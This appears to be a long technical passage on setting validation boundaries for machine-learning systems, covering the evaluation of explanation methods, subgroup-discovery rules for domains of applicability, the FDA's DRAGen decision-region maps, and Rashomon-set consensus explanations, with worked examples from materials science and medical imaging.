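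The same method can also score differently on different systems, so its score partly reflects the system being explained. Saporta and colleagues normally averaged the heat maps of 30 networks. When they used only the best single network for each finding, the heat maps overlapped less with the marked regions for all ten findings.

### Stability and sensitivity

Many evaluations treat agreement across systems as a strength of an explanation method. Arun and colleagues compared heat maps from two networks with the same architecture, and from two with different architectures, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images. XRAI had the highest similarity in every comparison. For pneumonia, its similarity was 0.836 with the same architecture and 0.754 with different ones.

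They acknowledge that the explanations of different models need not match, but consider some agreement desirable. However, XRAI's agreement across networks may come partly from the X-ray rather than the networks. XRAI failed the test with random weights for both diseases because its maps changed too little. It builds each map out of regions of the image, which may keep the maps similar whatever the network has learned.

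The benchmark for agreement came from pairs of networks trained to outline the disease, which reached 0.976 for pneumothorax. This is a questionable standard for explanations because those networks learned from the same outlines, so their maps should agree. But the classifiers learned only from labels and could rely on different parts of the image.

As with the control models, a good method has to give similar explanations for systems that work alike and different ones for systems that work differently. A method that always produced the same map would score perfectly on agreement but reveal nothing about the systems. Suppose one method's explanations have a similarity of 0.95 for pairs of systems that work alike and 0.94 for pairs that do not, while a second method's have similarities of 0.70 and 0.30. The second method is less stable but much more informative, because its explanations differ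 far more when the systems work differently.

Whether two systems count as alike depends on what the user wants to know. LIME gives model C and its variant the same attributions, which is appropriate if both features will always be present and equal. Occlusion gives them different attributions, which matters if one feature is sometimes missing in use, because C's score then falls by half while the variant's does not change. LIME has the lower infidelity for the variant, even though it does not distinguish the two models.

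### Methods that fail on every system

Even if no explanation method is best for every system, teams may be able to rule some out in general. This is reasonable when a method fails because of how it works. The average map used by Arun and colleagues does not depend on the network, so it can match what a network relies on only by coincidence. In the study by Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM's heat maps had only 14 by 14 cells, stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide, and a grid that coarse cannot trace the edge of a small lesion for any network.

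Failed experiments are weaker grounds for banning a method for every system. Guided backpropagation failed the test with random weights in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments but passed it for both diseases in Arun and colleagues' study. Integrated Gradients failed for both diseases, but Arun and colleagues ran this test on only one architecture. Their pass mark was the average similarity between a method's maps for different X-rays, so the result also depends on how much those maps normally vary. One failure shows that a method is not reliable for every system, but not that it is unreliable for program B.

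Ruling out bad methods shortens the hospital's list but does not rank the remaining methods for B. The hospital can rank them by repeating the comparison on B, which does not require retraining the program. If it has to choose a method before it has access to B, results from several systems with B's architecture and type of data are better evidence than results from A alone.

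## Two methods of drawing a validation boundary

A team using an explanation method still has to work out where a system is fit for use. Two other methods describe regions of inputs directly. Subgroup discovery searches for simple rules that describe the inputs on which a model's error is low, and a team can write those rules down as a boundary. DRAGen, the FDA's software for mapping decision regions, shows which class a network tends to choose for images just beyond its test data.

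### Rules for where error is low

Subgroup discovery is a data-mining technique that looks for groups of cases in which some quantity is unusual. In *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020) applied it to the errors of models that predict properties of materials. A rule defines each group by listing conditions joined by "and", such as "at least 50 atoms and an angle of at most 98.8°". The materials that meet every condition form the model's domain of applicability.

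A rule that covers three lucky cases can have a tiny error and still be useless, while a rule that covers everything cannot lower the error at all. Sutton and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the highest impact, which is coverage times error reduction:

$$\text{impact}(\sigma) = \frac{s}{k}\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} l_i - \frac1s\sum_{i \in I(\sigma)} l_i\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of test cases in the search, *I*(σ) is the set of cases that meet rule σ, *s* is the size of that set, and *l*ᵢ is the model's error on case *i*.

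Suppose a model's average error is 10. A rule that covers 20% of cases with an average error of 2 has an impact of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A rule that covers 60% with an average error of 6 has an impact of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the search selects it, although the error in its domain is three times as large. A team that needs low errors can change the balance between coverage and error reduction with a formula in the paper's supplement, where Sutton and colleagues raise coverage to the power γ and error reduction to the power 1 − γ. With γ at 0.25, the rule with an error of 2 scores higher, at 3.2 compared with 2.5. Foppa and Scheffler (2025) have the search return a collection of rules instead of settling on one balance, though they look for exceptional materials rather than low model error.

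Impact measures improvement over the model's average error, so even the best available rule may describe a domain where the errors are too large for practical use.

The search also needs a check on fresh data, because some rules will fit by luck. In their main study, Sutton and colleagues had 312 possible conditions, which give about five million three-condition rules alone. The software skips rules that cannot beat the best one so far, and it finished in 11 seconds. They searched for a rule on 500 test cases and measured its error on another 100. They did this six times, so that each case was used once for checking, and reported the rule found most often.

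### Three models of one curve

Sutton and colleagues first show the method on invented data with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The quantity to predict is *x*₁³ − *x*₁ plus noise that grows exponentially with *x*₂. Three models have comparable average errors but get different domains:

| Model | Domain |
|---|---|
| Linear | −0.3 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 0.3 |
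| Gaussian | −3.3 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 3.1 and *x*₂ ≤ 0.1 |
| Polynomial | −3.5 ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 0.1 |

A straight line fits the curve only in a narrow strip around zero. The Gaussian model predicts from nearby training points, so it does badly where the noise is strong and at the far ends of *x*₁, where the curve is steep and training points are rare. The polynomial model has the right shape for the curve and needs no limit on *x*₁. But it also fits some of the noise at high *x*₂, and because each coefficient affects predictions everywhere, this distorts its predictions at very low *x*₂ too.

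So (4, −1) is inside only the polynomial model's domain, and (0, 2) is inside only the linear model's. A team that used the polynomial model's boundary for the linear model would get both points wrong.

Such rules can also leave out regions where the linear model is accurate. The best straight line for these data is 5*x*₁, which crosses the curve at zero and at about ±2.4. The line is accurate in a strip around each crossing, but conditions joined by "and" always describe a single box, so the rule can include only one of the three strips.

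### Three models of 3,000 oxides

The main study used 3,000 oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium, which are candidates for the transparent conductors in solar cells and touch screens. The models predicted formation energy, a measure of a crystal structure's stability. All of them used the same learning algorithm and were trained on 2,400 oxides and tested on the other 600. They differed in how they turned a crystal into numbers. MBTR records which elements are present and the distances between pairs of atoms, SOAP records how densely neighbours surround each atom, and the *n*-gram model counts chains of bonded atoms.

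Sutton and colleagues counted errors above 24.9 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per metal atom as too large. This threshold is half the average energy gap between the most stable structure and the second most stable, so larger errors could lead a chemist to pick the wrong structure.

| | MBTR | SOAP | *n*-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all oxides (meV) | 14.2 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Average error in the domain (meV) | 7.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
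| Share of oxides in the domain | 44% | 78% | 52% |
| Errors too large, all oxides | 12.8% | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| Errors too large in the domain | 1.7% | 9.0% | 10.8% |

MBTR's domain contains oxides that meet three conditions: the repeating unit of the crystal has at least 50 atoms, one angle is within a set limit, and the average aluminium–oxygen distance is at most 2.06 ångströms. SOAP's rule uses only the shape of the repeating unit, and the *n*-gram rule combines shape with bond lengths. Based on the figures in the table, roughly 21% of MBTR's errors outside its domain are too large. A laboratory could reasonably use MBTR to screen oxides inside its domain, but not outside it.

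The 1.7% represents only about three oxides. Four of the six searches produced MBTR's rule, and about 176 oxides in their checking sets met it. The true share could be as high as 5%, which is still far below 12.8%. The check was also not completely independent, because each oxide in a checking set had helped to choose rules in the other five searches. This probably matters little, since MBTR's average error was 7.6 meV in both the search data and the checking data.

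A fourth model used only the chemical composition, not the arrangement of the atoms. Its average error was 65.5 meV overall and 60.2 meV in its domain, which covered 85% of the oxides. The method also returned a rule for this model, but the rule had no practical value.

### How much the three domains really differ

Sutton and colleagues measured the overlap between two domains as the number of oxides in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.57 for SOAP and MBTR, 0.61 for SOAP and *n*-gram, and 0.66 for MBTR and *n*-gram. They conclude that the rules describe substantially different groups of oxides.

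The sizes of the domains account for much of this. If a domain with 44% of the oxides lay entirely inside one with 78%, the overlap would be 44/78, or 0.56. The measured overlap between MBTR and SOAP is 0.57, so practically all of MBTR's domain lies inside SOAP's. By the same arithmetic, about nine-tenths of the *n*-gram domain lies inside SOAP's, and nearly nine-tenths of MBTR's lies inside the *n*-gram domain. The three domains therefore differ mostly in size.

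How far they extend depends in turn on the search settings. The results in the table come from a search that used relative error, which is each error divided by the true energy. When Sutton and colleagues used absolute error instead, the most common rule was the same for MBTR and SOAP. Each domain covered 65% of the oxides, with an average error of 8.9 meV for MBTR and 8.6 meV for SOAP, so MBTR no longer had an advantage. Even with relative error, putting more weight on error reduction gave SOAP a domain that matched MBTR's in both size and error. A laboratory that saw only the main results might reject SOAP for screening because of a search setting.

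Sutton and colleagues used relative error to bring out what distinguishes the models. Absolute error was correlated with formation energy in all the models, so a search on it partly picks out oxides with particular energies and makes the models look alike. For screening, the researchers accept that a team can search on absolute error directly.

Changing SOAP itself gives better evidence that the boundary depends on the system. SOAP considers only atoms within a cutoff distance, originally 10 ångströms, although the longest repeating units measure about 24. Its rule excluded units more than 3.87 times as long as their shortest side. Raising the cutoff to 20 ångströms left this condition almost unchanged, but raising it to 30 replaced the condition with a minimum length for the shortest side.

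### Why the domains need one shared set of features

MBTR describes each oxide with 1,400 numbers, SOAP with 681 and the *n*-gram model with 472. A rule based on MBTR's numbers might require the 812th to be below 0.3. A chemist could not tell which crystals meet that rule or design a new one that does. SOAP has no corresponding number, so nobody could work out where the two models' domains overlap.

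Sutton and colleagues therefore wrote all the rules in terms of a separate, short list of features: the lengths and angles of the repeating unit, its volume per atom, the number of atoms, the proportions of the three metals, and average distances between neighbouring atoms. The models do not need these features as inputs.

With a shared list, the search can find only weaknesses that can be described using the attributes on that list. If an eye-screening program fails on photographs with glare and the list contains only age, sex and camera, the best rule will miss the cause. The rule may instead specify a camera that happened to produce more glare in the test data.

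### Later methods for finding domains

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to classifiers. It scores each group by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The search can look for groups where the model does unusually well or badly.

Their experiments show how easily a search for weak spots goes wrong. They divided each dataset into four parts, for training the model, finding groups, testing significance and measuring the final results. A basic search that considered only AUROC returned groups of 22 to 29 cases on average, close to the minimum size of 20. Of the top five groups in each of five datasets, only one of the 25 passed the significance test, so the large failures the search found were mostly due to chance. The full method favours large groups with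 a balance of positive and negative cases and discards those that fail the test. On census data about income, its top groups averaged 6,492 people, and their AUROC was only 0.06 below the model's overall figure. The basic search's top groups averaged 27 people, and their AUROC was 0.92 below it.

Siegl and colleagues also planted a known fault by reversing a model's scores for 54 people. The full method ranked this group first, but the basic search missed it. The full method also missed it with two other performance measures, so whether a team finds a fault can depend on the measure it uses. On datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases to search, the significance test removed almost every group.

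Medical researchers have also searched for such rules. *Quantitative assessment of neonatal health using dried blood spot metabolite profiles and deep learning* (Chang, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on blood tests from 13,536 very premature babies in California to predict four serious complications. The team then searched for rules that picked out the roughly 20% of babies for whom the model worked best. They repeated the search on 3,299 babies in Ontario, and most rules performed similarly in both places. The rules that differed most tended to cover the fewest babies.

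The rules use ranks, such as the top fifth for some substance in the blood, and Chang and colleagues calculated the ranks separately for each place. The same rule can therefore mean different concentrations in California and Ontario, and a hospital would need to know the distribution among its own patients before applying a rule.

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups on which an AI/machine learning model may underperform* takes the opposite approach. It first finds the group of patients on whom a model does worst, then trains a simple, readable classifier to describe them. A team can then exclude patients who fit that description from the validated use.

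Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, criticise methods that trade coverage against error because they return only one connected region. They instead measure how densely the training data surround a new input, and count it as inside the domain if the density exceeds a cutoff. The domain can consist of several separate patches of any shape. There is no single correct definition of a domain, so they tried four, based on chemical similarity, individual errors, group errors, and the accuracy of the model's uncertainty estimates.

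This method allows more flexible shapes but misses most of what distinguishes one model from another, because density depends only on the training inputs and the model's errors affect only the cutoff. If two models are trained on the same inputs, the smaller domain must therefore lie inside the larger one. On the invented curve, the method could never give the linear model its narrow strip, because the data are as dense just outside the strip as inside it.

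*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) used the density method to decide which predictions to select for resource-intensive follow-up. The method correctly classified more than 90% of the materials as inside or outside the domain, and wrongly accepted 0.64%. But only about a tenth of the materials were outside the domain, so if the 0.64% is a share of all materials, the method accepted about 6% of those outside it.

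Precise limits can still do a poor job of identifying where a model is reliable. In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) searched for failures of CHGNet, a model that predicts the forces between atoms, and tightened its limits until they excluded those failures. The final limits included a maximum atomic number of 70 and a maximum average atomic mass. They then turned the limits into a formal proof that a computer can check. The proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, one of which concerns how reliable CHGNet is within the limits. In a test on 5,000 materials, CHGNet correctly handled only 7.2% of the 97 materials inside the limits, compared with the 6.8% expected from choosing materials at random.

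Of the 1,553 materials on which CHGNet failed in Basu and Chakraborty's tests, a model called MACE also failed on 1,335 (86%). This overlap is evidence against their conclusion that CHGNet and two other models fail on largely different materials, which would mean that each model needs its own limits. The test structures were also artificial, with atoms in positions that real crystals would not have.

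### Maps of regions beyond the test data

All the rule-based methods need test cases with known answers. If a hospital has no X-rays from patients over 70, these methods can't measure how often a network is wrong about those patients. Burgon and colleagues designed DRAGen for this situation. It records how a network classifies virtual blends of three real X-rays, sampled from the plane through all three, and how often it puts them in each class.

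The three X-rays always come from patients of the same sex, race, age group and COVID status, because a blend of X-rays from two women and a man, for example, would have no obvious sex to compare with the network's classification. If all three patients are women, the share of blends that the network classifies as female shows how much of the surrounding region it assigns to the patients' own class.

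To test whether this share predicts anything about real patients, Burgon and colleagues deliberately trained models on too narrow a population. They used only Black and white patients in their 40s or 60s, whom they divided by race, age, sex and COVID status into 16 subgroups. Each model averaged the scores of 20 ResNet-18 networks, trained with different random choices, to make the regions more consistent. The researchers made 50 sets of three X-rays for each subgroup, or 800 sets in all, and found that adding more hardly changed the results. They repeated the experiment with 25 different splits of the patients into training and evaluation data.

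In every task, one class, which Burgon and colleagues call the preferred class, took up a disproportionate share of the regions. The preferred classes were "female", "COVID negative", "60s" and "white". Accuracy on ordinary test images did not reliably indicate this preference, since the two classes in each task had similar accuracy. The threshold could not explain it either, because the researchers had set it to favour neither class.

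They then tested the ensembles on patients from the groups they had left out, such as women in their 70s when the task was recognising sex. The table shows the percentage of patients classified correctly, with the preferred class first in each pair.

| Task | Classes | Familiar groups | Groups left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID status | negative / positive | 64.1 / 63.8 | 75.7 / 57.2 |
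| Sex | female / male | 89.9 / 86.6 | 91.5 / 80.4 |
| Age | 60s / 40s | 79.9 / 73.6 | 78.6 / 75.6 |
| Race | white / Black | 79.2 / 80.0 | 76.8 / 78.6 |

For COVID status, the preferred class predicted the type of error. The ensembles missed 43% of infected patients in the new groups, compared with 36% in the familiar ones, and raised fewer false alarms. The average of their accuracies on infected and uninfected patients rose slightly, from 64.0% to 66.5%. AUROC barely fell in any task. It depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay the same when every score shifts towards one side of the threshold. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would not have noticed the extra missed infections.

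The prediction also held for sex, but not for age or race. The gap between the age groups shrank, and the ensembles remained slightly better at recognising Black patients than white ones, although "white" was the preferred class. Burgon and colleagues suggest that the networks could handle one unfamiliar attribute but not two. In the age and race tasks, only one attribute could be unfamiliar, whereas in the other tasks a patient's race and age could both be.

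Another test used patients whose correct class was not among the options. The ensembles classified 71.0% of patients of other races as white, in line with the preferred class. Of these 306 patients, 265 were Asian, so this may show only that the networks treated Asian patients' X-rays as more like those of white patients. The effect was weak for age, where the ensembles put 56.2% of patients in their 50s into the "60s" class, close to an even split.

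Burgon and colleagues had only four tasks, and with two classes, random guessing would predict the direction of the errors half the time. The preferred classes stayed the same across different divisions of the data, so the preferences are unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But this consistency does not show that the link between preferred class and later errors will hold for other networks.

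### The limits of the maps

A virtual X-ray does not come from a real patient, so it has no correct label. Burgon and colleagues assume that a blend still resembles the subgroup of its three originals, and say that this needs further study. Until someone confirms this assumption, the share of blends that the network assigns to each class is not an error rate. If the network classifies 30% of the blends of three infected patients as negative, it will not necessarily miss 30% of infected patients.

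The researchers tested one architecture on one type of X-ray from one data collection, and do not know what determines which class is preferred. They suspect the cause is something they kept constant, such as the architecture, the data source or the training method. Since decision regions vary between architectures, the preferred class might well be the other one in a different network for the same task.

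They also state that the method cannot rank two models by how well they generalise. Suppose model P assigns 60% of its regions to "negative" and model Q assigns 75%. Q is not necessarily worse for new patients, because these percentages do not measure how far the boundaries lie from those patients, and nobody has a good way to measure that distance.

The FDA added DRAGen to its catalogue of tools for assessing medical devices in September 2025. According to the catalogue entry, the tool gives insight into whether false positives or false negatives are more likely in new populations. It works only with two-class image classifiers, and the number of images it needs for a reliable estimate is unknown. Burgon, Petrick and colleagues describe their demonstration as a non-clinical example in their poster, *Predicting AI model behavior on unrepresented subgroups*, and plan to extend it to clinical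 tasks.

Image generators may provide an alternative to blends. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) presents a generator that takes age, sex and race as inputs and can produce medical images for combinations missing from its training data. The generated images made estimates of classifier performance in rare subgroups more accurate. Because the user specifies the attributes, each image has an intended label, which a blend lacks. However, the label is reliable only if the generator is accurate. If a disease looks different in older patients and the training data contains no examples of this, the generator may show the disease as it appears in younger patients, which would make the classifier seem more accurate than it is. The evidence so far comes from two tests on held-out combinations, with three training runs per method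 in each.

### What each method can bound

A rule can support a specific claim, such as that, for oxides of a certain size and shape, 1.7% of MBTR's errors are too large. A user can check the rule's conditions before running the model. However, the rate is an average over oxides like those in the test data and does not limit the error for any one of them. It also does not apply everywhere the rule's conditions are met. MBTR's rule sets a minimum of 50 atoms and no maximum, so it admits a structure with 500 atoms, although the largest in the data have about 80. A team should add the limits of its test data to any rule it finds.

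For the COVID task, DRAGen could support a warning that missed infections are likely to become more common than false alarms in patient groups nobody has tested. It provides neither a rate nor a condition on inputs. The hospital might respond to such a warning by limiting use to the tested ages, or by first collecting X-rays of infected older patients, which would allow a search for rules that cover the new group.

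Neither method can distinguish eye-screening programs A and B, which agree on every photograph in the team's collection. They make identical errors on those photographs, so a search for rules gives the same result for both. Blending photographs does not help, because bleeding equals deposit in every photograph and therefore in every blend. The blends lie on the same diagonal as the data, where A and B always agree.

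The rule can also be ambiguous. Suppose program A is most accurate when both amounts are at most 0.6, and that "bleeding at most 0.6" and "deposit at most 0.6" select the same photographs in the team's collection. The software used by Sutton and colleagues keeps only one rule from each set that selects the same cases, so the team would see one of these rules and might not know about the other. The deposit rule would admit a photograph with heavy bleeding of 0.9 and a deposit hidden by glare, which the bleeding rule would exclude. To guard against this, the team can list all the rules that select the same cases and require an input to meet every one, at least until it has tested photographs on which the rules disagree.

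## When one explanation method is enough to set a validation boundary

A team that sets a validation boundary from one explanation method relies on an argument. The method shows that the system's outputs depend on certain features, and the system did well in tests where those features were clear, so it should do well wherever they are clear. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to this system.
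2. Another sound method would not move the boundary materially.
3. The explanation holds between the test points, and beyond them as far as the boundary reaches.
4. The explanation still holds after the team retrains or replaces the system.

### Evidence for each premise

The team has to test an explanation's faithfulness on the system it is validating, because a method that ranks high on another system may not be faithful on this one. The team can change only the features the explanation names and check whether the outputs change as the explanation predicts. It can then change only the other features and check that the outputs barely change. Even a faithful explanation can describe a system that performs badly, such as a program that mistakes dirt on the lens for disease, so the team still has to measure the error rate inside the boundary by testing.

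To find out whether another method would move the boundary, the team has to repeat the whole procedure with that method, through to writing the limit. Comparing attributions is not enough, because two methods can rank features differently and still lead to limits that admit nearly the same inputs. The team also needs to decide beforehand what counts as a material change, such as one that affects more than 5% of expected inputs or pushes the error rate above its tolerance. The other method should have passed its own control tests and should not share the original method's main assumptions, such as the choice of baseline.

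For a few models, mathematics can show that certain explanation methods agree. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2023) considers additive models, whose score is a sum of separate functions of each feature. For these models, interventional SHAP gives exactly the same attributions as Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, if both use the whole dataset as background. Conditional SHAP can still give different values, as it does for eye-screening program A, which is additive.

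To check untested inputs between the test points, the team needs fresh random samples from inside the boundary and extra tests near its edges. A verification program can sometimes prove that small changes to an input leave the output the same. For conditions beyond the test points, the team needs to run new tests or draw the boundary to exclude those conditions. Neither the rules for a domain of applicability nor DRAGen's maps can replace these tests, because the rules depend on the test cases used to find them and the maps give no error rates.

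The team doesn't need the premise about retraining as long as it uses one fixed version and limits its claim to that version. If the claim has to cover future versions, the team should retrain the system several times and test every copy inside the same boundary. The worst copy matters more than the average because the team might deploy it. If five copies make 6, 7, 8, 9 and 30 errors on the same 600 inputs, the average error rate is 2%, but the worst copy's error rate is 5%.

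### One rule, the overlap or the union

Suppose a team has an eye-screening program, 1,000 held-out photographs and two explanation methods. One method leads the team to rule 1, which admits photographs with clearly visible bleeding. The other leads to rule 2, which admits photographs with clearly visible fatty deposits. The team writes both rules before looking at the program's results on these photographs.

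Rule 1 admits 600 photographs, and the program makes 6 errors on them. Rule 2 admits 500, with 15 errors. Both rules admit 400 of these photographs, with 2 errors. Of the rest, 200 are admitted only by rule 1, with 4 errors, and 100 only by rule 2, with 13 errors.

| Boundary | Photographs admitted | Errors | Error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
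| Rule 2 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Overlap (both rules) | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Union (either rule) | 700 | 19 | 2.7% | 4.0% |

The second method moves the boundary substantially. A team that had used it alone would have seen an error rate of 3% and no sign that 13 of the 15 errors came from a fifth of the photographs. With only the first method, the team would have set a much better boundary, but it could not have known from the explanation that the boundary was better.

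The overlap has the lowest error rate, but it is not necessarily the best choice. Suppose a doctor reads every photograph that the boundary excludes. Moving from the union to rule 1 gives the doctor 100 more photographs to read and avoids 13 errors by the program, or about one error for every 8 photographs. Moving from rule 1 to the overlap adds another 200 photographs and avoids 4 more errors, or one for every 50.

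The evidence for that last step is also weak. If rule 1's six errors fell at random among its 600 photographs, at least four would land among the 200 outside the overlap about one time in ten, so the team has only a weak reason to exclude those 200. But it has good reason to exclude the 100 photographs that only rule 2 admits. They contain 13 errors, compared with 2 in the 400 that both rules admit, and chance could hardly explain that difference.

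Suppose the program makes 60 errors on the full set of 1,000 photographs, and the team replaces it with another program that also makes 60. Both are 94% accurate, but the new program makes 30 of its errors on the 600 photographs covered by rule 1. Its error rate there is 5%, five times the old program's rate, so the boundary that was sound for the old program is wrong for the new one. The team can discover this without explaining the new program, by running it on the same 600 photographs and counting the errors.

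### What 300 fresh tests can establish

Once the team has compared four boundaries on the same photographs, the winner may owe part of its low error rate to luck. The team should therefore fix the boundary and test it on new photographs drawn at random from those it admits. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

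$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

Zero failures in 300 tests put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Passing 300 tests without a failure is harder than it may seem. If the program's true failure rate inside rule 1 is 1%, it has only a 5% chance of doing so. At the overlap's rate of 0.5%, the chance is 22%. To have a 90% chance, the program would need a failure rate of about 0.035%. If it fails three times, the expected number at a rate of 1%, the upper limit on its failure rate is 2.6%. The team also can't keep repeating the test until the program passes without a failure, because the 95% confidence level would no longer apply.

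The limit applies to the average failure rate across the kinds of photograph the team sampled. Suppose 5 of the 300 had glare. Even with no failures among those 5, the failure rate for photographs with glare could be as high as 45%. If glare is more common at a new clinic, the overall limit of 1% may not hold there.

### Statements that all good models support

Retraining a model can change its explanation, so several researchers have proposed explaining many good models at once. This helps with the premise about retraining, but it doesn't test whether another explanation method would move the boundary, because these proposals apply the same method to every model.

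Laberge and colleagues keep only the statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. For a given input, they first keep the features whose attributions have the same sign in all the models. They then compare these features in pairs. If φᵢ(*h*, *x*) is the attribution of feature *i* for model *h* at input *x*, feature *j* ranks at least as high as feature *i* when

$$|\phi_i(h,x)| \le |\phi_j(h,x)| \quad \text{for every model } h \text{ in the Rashomon set}$$

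If some models rank feature *i* above feature *j* and others rank *j* above *i*, the two features are incomparable. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked.

In the first example, the correct output depends on *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the same way, depends less on *x*₃, and does not depend on *x*₄. Five neural networks with similar errors were explained at one input where *x*₁ and *x*₂ were equal. Four networks ranked *x*₂ above *x*₁, and one ranked *x*₁ first. Averaging the attributions put *x*₂ ahead, at 4.65 compared with 3.90, which suggests a difference that does not exist in the data. The network that ranked *x*₁ first had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no good reason to ignore it. The partial order puts *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, leaves *x*₁ and *x*₂ unranked relative to each other, and drops *x*₄ because the sign of its attribution differed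 between networks.

With a linear model, the calculation can cover every model in the Rashomon set. Take two features that each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and explain the input (1, 1). Each attribution then equals the feature's weight. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights of the best model, *r* the correlation between the features, and δ the extra squared error that the team tolerates. By the formula that Laberge and colleagues derive, the difference between the two attributions ranges over

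$$(w_1 - w_2) \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{1-r}}$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, and δ is 0.01. If the features are uncorrelated, the difference lies between 0.06 and 0.34, so every good model ranks the first feature higher. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference lies between −0.25 and 0.65, so good models can rank the features differently, which makes them incomparable. Both attributions are still positive in every good model, so the team can say that each feature raises the score but not which one matters more.

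Laberge and colleagues require all the models to agree because majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three models rank features as *a*, *b*, *c*, as *b*, *c*, *a*, and as *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three put *a* above *b*, two put *b* above *c*, and two put *c* above *a*, so no ranking fits all three majorities. With ten features, this can happen even with majorities of 90%. The drawback of requiring full agreement is that a statement is ruled out if it fails for even one model in 1,000.

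Raising the tolerance admits more models, which can remove statements but not add them. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the share of statements that survive against the tolerance. In their study of house prices, they chose the tolerance at a bend in the curve because they did not want a slightly higher one to overturn their statements, but they acknowledge that there is no settled rule for this choice. They also removed features that correlated strongly with others, expecting them to increase disagreement. Removing these features gives a fuller partial order, but a team setting a validation boundary may need to keep them, because the boundary often concerns inputs where the correlation breaks down.

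A feature can matter even if it is missing from the partial order. Bleeding and deposit both have positive interventional attributions in programs A and B, so the partial order for these programs contains both features, unranked. A team might sensibly require both to be visible. Suppose we add two programs that match the scores of A and B throughout the data, one using only bleeding and the other only deposit. Each feature now has an attribution of zero in one program and a positive attribution in the others, so both drop out and the partial order is empty, although every program depends on at least one of them. A team that assumed missing features were unimportant would require neither to be visible.

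### How many good models a consensus covers

Random forests average the outputs of many decision trees. Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least *m* of them. They can find a feature's lowest attribution across these forests without building them, because it equals the average of the feature's *m* lowest attributions from single trees. On census data about income, they chose *m* = 798, which guaranteed an error rate of at most 17%, about 3 percentage points above the best.

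These forests are very similar, since any two forests of 798 trees drawn from the same 1,000 share at least 596. A statement that holds for all of them could still be false for a good forest with fewer trees, or for a good model of another class.

For one woman with a low predicted income, the attribution of gender was close to zero in all the forests. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company facing a lawsuit could use this to argue that none of its models rely on gender. That argument is weaker because the result covers only forests built from these trees, and because the models also used the person's family relationship, which can stand in for gender and often appeared in the partial orders.

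### A reliability score and its thresholds

Thackshanaramana's reliability score is easier to compute than a partial order. It takes *k* models that give an input the same label and averages the rank correlation between their attributions over all pairs of models:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\big(\phi(M_i,x),\, \phi(M_j,x)\big)$$

Thackshanaramana considers an explanation stable enough to report if its score is above 0.7 and tentative if it is between 0.5 and 0.7. No single model's explanation should count as definitive if the score is below 0.5. To check these thresholds, Thackshanaramana computed the score from four models and compared their explanations with a fifth model's. The fifth agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the thresholds may work less well elsewhere because they came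 from the same datasets as the check. Only about a quarter of scores were above 0.7, so most cases would have no explanation stable enough to report.

An average can hide a consistent disagreement. Suppose the rankings from four tree models correlate at 0.95 with one another and at 0.40 with the ranking from a linear model. Six pairs at 0.95 and four at 0.40 average 0.73, so the explanation counts as stable even though the linear model's ranking differs from the rest. Replacing one of the trees with another linear model could push the score below 0.7 without any change to the system in use. A partial order has the opposite weakness, because the linear model alone could remove most of the order's statements.

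A high score is evidence that explanations agree, but it does not directly measure errors. Five models trained on the same photographs may all fail on glare and still have similar explanations. Low scores are more useful because a team can use them to find cases worth testing further.

### Finding models that differ

Both proposals depend on which models the team collects. Retraining with new random seeds may produce many nearly identical models and miss a good one that relies on different inputs. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2026) argue that a sampling method should accept any kind of model and any measure of error, and return a small set of good models with different attributions.

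An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024), describes their method, which starts from one trained model and doesn't change its internals. The researchers alter one feature's values in growing steps before they reach the model. They treat each alteration, combined with the original model, as a new model, and keep it if the error stays within the tolerance. After repeating this for every feature, they measure the range of each feature's importance across the set.

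The new method was compared with TreeFARMS, which lists every good decision tree of limited size. On records of criminal defendants, TreeFARMS returned more than 20,000 trees at a tolerance of 10%. In the 2024 experiments, TreeFARMS found the widest range of importance for single features, followed by the new method, which found the widest range for pairs of features. The 2026 paper reports ranges at least as wide as those from exhaustive methods, using up to about 100 times fewer models.

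A set with a wide range can still miss some kinds of good model. If the original program reads only bleeding, altering the deposit values has no effect on it, so this search will never produce a program that reads deposit. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) instead samples good models from several model classes and many settings, and excludes a class if its models perform too poorly. Such a set is more relevant than variations on one network for a team that may later replace a neural network with a tree ensemble.

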